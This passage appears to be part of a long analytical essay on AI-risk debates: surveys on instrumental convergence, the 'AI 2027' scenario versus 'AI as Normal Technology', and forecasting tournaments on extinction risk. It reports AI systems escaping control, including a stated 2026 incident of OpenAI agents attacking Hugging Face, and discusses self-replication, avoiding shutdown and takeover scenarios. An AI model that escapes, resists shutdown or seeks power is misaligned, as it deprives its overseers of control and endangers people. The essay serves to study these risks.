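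−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.16

That would account for most of the −0.23 correlation, even if knowing the term made no difference among safety researchers or among everyone else. The familiarity figures are guesses, and the paper doesn't report a correlation that excludes safety researchers.

Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 percent of the sample agreed while barely knowing the term or not knowing it at all. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to Omohundro's claim.

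Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four texts, then asked for their views again. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the texts had similar effects.

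This is the only causal evidence in the survey, and it neither supports nor refutes the teaching proposal. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, and messages about the scientific consensus on climate change moved people's own beliefs far less than that. Participants also read only a short extract, which may have less effect than a course on instrumental convergence.

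At least three explanations fit the correlation. The concept may persuade people who learn it. People who are already worried may read about AI safety and pick up the vocabulary. Or people's social circles may explain both the knowledge and the worry, because someone who joins a safety group hears the terms and meets people who are worried. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which fits this last explanation well. Neither correlation shows that teaching people a concept would change how worried they are.

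Gallow and Thorstad know the instrumental convergence thesis far better than most people who worry about it, and they are unconvinced. A fair course would include their objections, so it might make some people less concerned and others more so.

An experiment could test persuasion directly. Researchers who don't know the thesis would be randomly assigned to read the argument with its name, the same argument without the name, the name with a one-line definition, or a text of equal length on an unrelated concept. They would rate their concern before reading, immediately afterwards and a month later. If the argument persuades people, concern should rise in both groups that read it. Any difference between those two groups would be an effect of the name.

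Testing whether worried people seek out the vocabulary would require measuring concern among researchers who don't yet know the terms, then checking a year later who has learned them. The influence of social circles is harder to isolate, but a safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline cases by lottery. If those admitted became more worried than those turned away, and the reading experiment had found no effect, the social contact would be a more likely cause than the concepts themselves.

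Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 for the four texts. Field's survey had 111 respondents, but the latest AI Impacts survey had more than 2,000 and could have included such an experiment.

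## AI 2027 and AI as normal technology as rival positions

"Orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" each refer to a single claim, while the titles of two texts from April 2025, the scenario "AI 2027" and the essay "AI as Normal Technology", have become names for whole outlooks on AI. Both titles have misled people about what the authors believe.

### What the two texts claim

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly. The story's central claim is that superhuman AI will change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

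In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain uses its models to speed up research on better models, which then speed up the research further. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, and by the end of 2027 AI far outperforms people at every mental task.

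The story then splits into two endings. In the one the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI systems with goals nobody intended kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and regains control. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team had also tried to write a happy ending that required a much longer slowdown, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

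Two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades. They argue that there are separate limits on how fast people can invent methods, build products with them, and then change how they and their organisations work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

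Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI does harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. This leaves many chances to limit the damage through audits, monitoring and restricted access, even if nobody solves the alignment problem.

### What would count against them

AI 2027 makes many dated predictions. By mid-2026, China has begun to merge its companies' AI research. In late 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Its authors wanted others to be able to judge later who had been right. But a wrong detail doesn't refute the scenario, because they expected many details to be wrong. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent probability to the particular goals they assigned to the AI. The argument depends much more on the multiplier than on these details.

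Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer predictions and put no dates on them. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction would be undermined if AI systems repeatedly and clearly beat such teams in contests, but not if they tied. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

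The main thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* is harder to test. It predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities improve quickly, so no benchmark score can refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) accepts that the thesis can seem almost tautological to people who share its assumptions, and says that it is as much a prescription as a prediction. The guide also concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in *AI 2027*.

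The two sides disagree about what the crux is. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, treated recursive self-improvement as central in his reply to the essay and was surprised that the essay said so little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was talking past them and that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. A name for a whole outlook gives opponents much more to disagree about, including the crux itself, than the single sentence that divided Müller and Cannon from Häggström.

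### How people use the names

The University College London researchers used "normal technology" to sum up how their respondents saw AI, although those respondents had answered nine months before the essay appeared. The research organisation Epoch AI, meanwhile, describes a yearly forecasting survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research causes a surge in AI's abilities, which brings a range of dangers. The name no longer implies the year 2027, since Epoch AI's description doesn't mention a year and the median respondent expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

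Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" contradict its title in their own titles. Alexander called his reply "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". A year later, *AI is not normal technology* made many of the same points, though its writer had not read Alexander's reply.

Journalists quickly covered both texts. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) covered *AI 2027* in the week of its release. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) discussed the two together in June. The New York Times later ran three opinion pieces in a month that discussed *AI as Normal Technology* in depth.

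The debate also reached officials. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in May 2025 while discussing an AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article. Narayanan presented his argument at a World Bank conference, with slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to his research group, the AI Futures Project.

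These appearances show that the authors gained access to officials, but not that they changed any decisions. The Senate hearing came weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn a huge audience to warnings of extinction, so senators had other reasons to invite a former OpenAI researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor say they heard from people in charge of AI strategy in several industries who already thought along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. If so, the essay mostly gave these people confidence in a view they already held.

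### The cost of a date

When *AI 2027* came out, none of its three main authors thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027. The year in the title was the mode of their forecasts, or the most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30 percent. The cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029, the median year.

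Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but slipped to 2028 before publication. Lifland said on AXRP that moving the story to a later year would have taken a lot of work. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 was the mode and that the authors' medians were later.

The table shows their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April dates follow from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

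| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

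Newspapers covered the forecasts in January 2026, when the predicted dates were at their latest, and presented the change as a retreat. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had exaggerated the shift by comparing the old mode with a new median. The articles had also attributed to Kokotajlo a result that used Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The project conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

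Other reports were less accurate. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, people die in only one of the endings, and that happens in 2030. The date seems to combine the month the scenario was published with the year in its title.

The title also affected what people discussed. Lifland said it had drawn more attention to the date of AGI than the team expected. He partly welcomed this, because many people had come to accept that AGI could arrive soon. But the AI Futures Project considers the speed of progress after AGI at least as important, and says it gets far less attention. Lifland was also disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, although the team had offered prizes. Writing a scenario is much harder than arguing about a year. The group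 called its next major scenario, published in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, so it apparently still thinks dated titles are worth using.

### The trouble with "normal"

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common reading of "normal" as "unimportant", pointing out that cars and social media had profound effects that nobody foresaw. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but doubted that it would convey their opposition to treating AI as exceptional.

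Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because the model disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their thesis doesn't depend on how quickly models improve. Some of their new supporters had evidently read the title as a claim that AI progress would stall.

The law professor Paul Ohm thinks the ambiguity of "AI as normal technology" is useful. In *The New “Normal”* (2026), a review for the online law journal Jotwell, he predicts "constructive misinterpretation" and says the phrase can unite people who disagree about much else. He is an example himself, since he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too little attention to the power of a few technology companies. The one-sentence statement on extinction gained signatories in much the same way.

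Ohm also thinks the phrase "AI as normal technology" puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology. That would be fair if everyone agreed that electricity and the internet were the right comparisons, but the two sides dispute this. Calling AI normal makes those comparisons feel like the default without giving a reason for them.

### What the authors agreed on

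In July 2025, members of both camps attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the authors together and drafted a joint article. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in the magazine Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

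The article lists 11 points of agreement. In the table, "strong AGI" means AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides agree that | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
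| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether that is likely |
| AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this says about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
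| Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| Today's AI must not run critical systems | Whether AI could take over such responsibilities later |
| AI companies should accept audits and publish their safety measures | |
| Governments need the expertise to track AI | |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | |
| A secret, rapid leap in AI's abilities would be dangerous | Whether such a leap is likely |

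The names partly shaped the wording of the first two points. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that they weren't sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal". The joint article does roughly that, with strong AGI as the dividing line. Both sides could accept this because they expect to reach strong AGI at such different times. The points about audits and government expertise are more substantial, because people can act on them now without knowing who is right about 2035.

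The names probably hid some of this agreement. Members of the two teams had debated each other several times and were still surprised by how little they disagreed about the next few years. People who knew only the titles had less reason than they did to expect agreement.

But the names also made it clear whom to invite, and they made the agreement newsworthy. If two unknown researchers had agreed that audits were useful, probably nobody would have reported it. The agreement came out of conversation, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that moderated discussions had worked much better for them than exchanging written rebuttals. The agreement covers only the authors, and someone who says "normal technology" to mean that AI doesn't matter has not accepted the fifth point.

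### What happened in 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues regularly grade their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent, and by August it was 70 to 90 percent.

In the story, AI takes over coding completely around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of the pace, this would take 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, until August 2027. At 65 percent, it would take about 32 months, until December. However, the grade depends on the method. In February, counting every prediction separately gave a median of 84 percent. The August calculation left out some older predictions, so the higher grade may not mean that progress had sped up.

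*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges mistakes in AI 2027's predictions. China had apparently not merged its AI projects. The largest error was about public concern, which had not risen at all on the survey measure the forecasters had chosen.

Even if every prediction in *AI 2027* had been correct so far, that would be weak evidence for its central claim. *AI 2027* bases its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and both sides agree about much of the near future. Epoch AI's results also suggest that people can forecast the near term equally well while disagreeing about the long term. For the end of 2025, forecasters predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast no better overall than those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast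 how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, a good result but only for forecasts one year ahead.

Revenue growth is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Customers rarely increase their spending that fast on something they hardly use. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies buy a tool long before they reorganise around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, but programmers can test its work far more easily than a hospital can test a diagnosis, so other fields may not adopt AI as quickly.

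Evidence about the feedback loop is more relevant to the dispute. In surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times and then four times as fast. METR, which evaluates AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast. Coding is only one part of AI research, so the effect on overall progress is smaller. AI may also be getting better at choosing which experiments to run. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at this. All this favours *AI 2027*, although nobody has established how large the effect is. The joint article expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, which looks too cautious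 given this evidence.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. This also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controlling AI without solving alignment didn't seem particularly hard. It shows that a leading developer found control hard, though one failure doesn't show that control is impossible.

AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" differ most about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. AI 2027's central claim is that a feedback loop will then make research many times faster. That claim will be wrong if AI takes over all coding in 2027 but research barely speeds up, and it will be right if the speedup comes later than the title suggests, say in 2032.

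## Structured debates between experts and forecasters

The teams behind AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" found common ground by talking, but nobody recorded whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed. The Forecasting Research Institute tracked participants' risk estimates in two projects, in 2022 and 2023, and found that they barely converged even after people with opposing views on AI explained their views to each other.

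### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them a reason to share good arguments.

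In the tournament described in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe, which could fall short of extinction, the experts' median was 12 percent and the superforecasters' was 2.13 percent. Karger et al. report "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament.

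In their later journal article, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast wouldn't embarrass them for decades. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, much as Bensinger had overestimated his colleagues' concern.

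Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 could still give ordinary answers about 2024. The overestimates are better evidence, because the believers were wrong about what other people would say.

Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the institute lists AI researchers among the experts. He admitted that he had been unprepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

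### Eight weeks on one question

The institute designed its next project partly to test these objections. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved many of them.

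The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be humanity's most important century. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

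The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
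| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typing error. At least 15 of the 22 participants therefore changed their minds to some extent.

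Little of the change in the concerned group can be attributed to the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were starting to respond, and three of the six gave those responses as their reason. There was no control group that followed the news but skipped the debate, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

One of the three had lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a coordinated slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. This participant mentioned a shift in public opinion "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". The one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out the day before the project ended, so the participant almost certainly meant that one. This is a rare case of someone citing a priority statement as a reason for changing an estimate, and it made them less worried.

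Another concerned participant had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The project's definition of catastrophe excludes most such futures, although the AI Impacts questions about disempowerment include them. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

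A looser definition would not necessarily have brought the groups' estimates closer. When the institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within five years, the groups' median answers were 32 and 1 percent.

### How a crux changes an estimate

The participants also had to look for cruxes, events whose outcome would change their estimates most. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 37 questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Thirty-three were meant to take ten minutes each to forecast, and the other four took about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the risk if it happened. The institute then calculated what their risk estimate must be if it didn't.

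The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The institute illustrates this crux with a concerned participant and a sceptical one, under the pseudonyms Yael and Blake. Their result was the median among all 121 possible pairs of a concerned and a sceptical participant.

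Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9 percent. Yael also thought METR had a 31.5 percent chance of reaching this conclusion, and would then raise the estimate to 30.5 percent. The present estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is Yael's estimate in the case where METR does not reach the conclusion, then:

22.9 = 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × *x*

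This makes *x* 19.4 percent. Yael would therefore go up by 7.6 points or down by 3.5, and the expected size of the change is:

0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5 ≈ 4.8 points

The expected change in Yael's level of worry is zero, because the possible rise and fall cancel out when weighted by probability. If Yael expected to be more worried on average in 2030, Yael should be more worried now.

Blake started at 0.20 percent and gave the METR conclusion a 15 percent chance. Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22 percent if METR reached it and fall to 0.196 percent if not, so the expected size of the change is only about 0.006 percentage points.

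The two are now 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart if METR reached the conclusion and 19.2 if it didn't. To find the expected gap, the institute had to choose a probability between Yael's and Blake's, and used 22.2 percent (the geometric mean of their odds):

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best crux would therefore bring them about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35 percent of the disagreement. Their figures probably differ because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

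Even this small convergence depends on the compromise probability. With Yael's 31.5 percent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so Yael expects no convergence. With Blake's 15 percent, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks METR will probably find nothing and Yael will then worry less.

The median sceptic gave the METR conclusion a 1 percent chance and expected that, if it came, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The chance they gave the METR conclusion looks far too low since OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control in the summer of 2026, although the question also requires the ability to replicate and acquire resources. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics respond to such events as they predicted.

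### What each side would accept as evidence

Few other events would change both groups' estimates. The table gives medians for some of the most and least informative questions. For comparison, the concerned group's usual estimate is 25 percent and the sceptics' is 0.1 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance of event (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
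|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR reaches its conclusion | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| US government requires testing before release | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |

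For each group, the most informative question was whether people who already agreed with it would change their minds. The concerned group would give some weight to superforecasters becoming worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers. One sceptic, "Gus", explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The institute suspects that participants treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, which is a reasonable kind of deference.

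Six events would not change the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group, and two of them involve instrumental convergence. In one of these two, at least 40 percent of a panel of 100 biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The concerned group gave this a 50 percent chance and the sceptics 30 percent.

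These participants therefore expected that an expert survey supporting a named thesis would change nothing. They did consider the thesis important, and many would have responded if an AI system had behaved as the thesis describes. The imagined panel also included no AI researchers, so a survey of people closer to the subject might carry more weight.

Another popular topic, economic growth, widened the disagreement between the groups. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2 percent. Ten participants thought such growth would signal higher risk, for instance because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would signal lower risk, because people would have to control AI fairly well to profit from it so much. The other four saw no connection.

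All these calculations assume that people know how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median estimate rose to 37 percent in a scenario where AI caused two deadly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. When participants spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, the median fell to 17 percent, below their usual estimate. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered theirs during the project because of policy.

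### Why so few people moved

The project most directly tested whether the two sides disagreed because they lacked time or understanding. At the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other's own list. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence in one place, and "strong" evidence in another, that the disagreement didn't come from a failure to understand. Moderate seems right, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained of being misunderstood. But if lack of time had been the main obstacle, the sceptics should have changed their views more than they did in 80 hours.

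The choice of participants made changes of opinion less likely. The institute picked sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1 percent during a four-month tournament about these risks, and concerned people whose estimates it expected to be above 10 percent. The result therefore shows how hard it is to persuade committed opponents. A researcher with no settled view might respond differently to the same arguments.

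Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. Most sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of events, any of which might not happen, while many concerned participants thought survival needed everything to go right. If extinction requires four steps, each with a 20 percent chance, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. If survival requires three safeguards to hold, each with a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 27 percent. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. Both calculations are correct, and the difference between them comes from their assumptions.

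The sceptics preferred to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Evidence about a single step or safeguard wouldn't show which of these approaches to the problem is right. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but not on whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something more intelligent.

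This probably leads to distrust. A sceptic who thinks alignment researchers reason badly has no reason to follow them if they become less worried. Personal dislike seems to have mattered less, since seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

Very low estimates also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't coherently see more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. Almost any question about the next few years will look uninformative to such a person.

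The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind, important tasks to remain for humans, and businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly.

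The institute asked about a broader set of disasters, which included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being caused by AI. The table gives the median probability that at least one of them would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up.)

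80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. The two groups' totals were similar, but their fears differed. For the period before 2100, the concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction at 12 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.02 percent. The sceptics were more worried that people would misuse AI and cause a large drop in well-being, which they gave a 4 percent chance and the concerned group gave 2 percent.

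Near-term cruxes did so little partly because 2100 is far away, but the main cause seems to be the participants' assumptions about how the world changes. Yael and Blake would disagree by at least 19 points whatever METR found, and the sceptics' reasons for expecting a slow transition rest on the same assumptions. Those assumptions are hard to test when the outcome is so distant.

Scholars in other fields who work with their opponents often report some change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of these scholars had run studies together and could refer to the results, whereas the AI participants mostly had arguments and forecasts. The self-reports also don't measure how far anyone's beliefs moved, and if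 a shift of any size counts, most of the AI participants changed their minds too.

### The expert panel and a misreported figure

In November 2025, the institute announced its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute regularly asks the panel's AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters for forecasts, but does not ask them to persuade each other. Repeated forecasts from the same people could show how opinions change as AI develops, which a single debate cannot.

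The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, in which the two groups disagreed much less than they did about extinction and gave similar answers to most questions. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. Experts gave an even chance that three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032, and superforecasters gave the same odds for a year later. Where the groups differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

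An earlier round led to a public correction. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each as the best match for actual progress. On average, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as a 23 percent chance that rapid progress would happen.

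These are different quantities, because panelists may disagree in 2030 about what has happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has only a 10 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 17 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her expected share is:

0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 17 ≈ 23 percent

Someone who put the chance at 23 percent and expected the whole panel to recognise the right scenario would give the same share. The published answer therefore can't show which of these views represents the panel's. Bouchard compared the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55 percent of the vote as a 55 percent chance that he would win the election.

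The question lets the institute score forecasts against the panel's own verdict, since no official body will rule in 2030 on whether AI progress was "rapid". Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended calling the results probabilities for this reason, while agreeing to make clear that they were about the best-matching scenario.

Bouchard set out the objection on 20 November, and a forum user called titotal helped persuade the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed the report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction took less than two weeks. Most misreadings of the AI Impacts survey lasted far longer, and many were never corrected. It helped that the critics could see the exact question and that one of the authors answered them in public.

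Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that panelists had no option for stagnation, but this did not lead to a similar change. Murphy replied that panelists could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less progress than it described, and that some thought AI had already reached it. Bouchard worried that the three descriptions would still anchor people's answers. Testing that would require giving some panelists a different set of scenarios. AI has since advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming that the slow scenario now looks too modest in those fields, but this doesn't show whether the descriptions influenced the original answers.

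### Poor forecasts and trust

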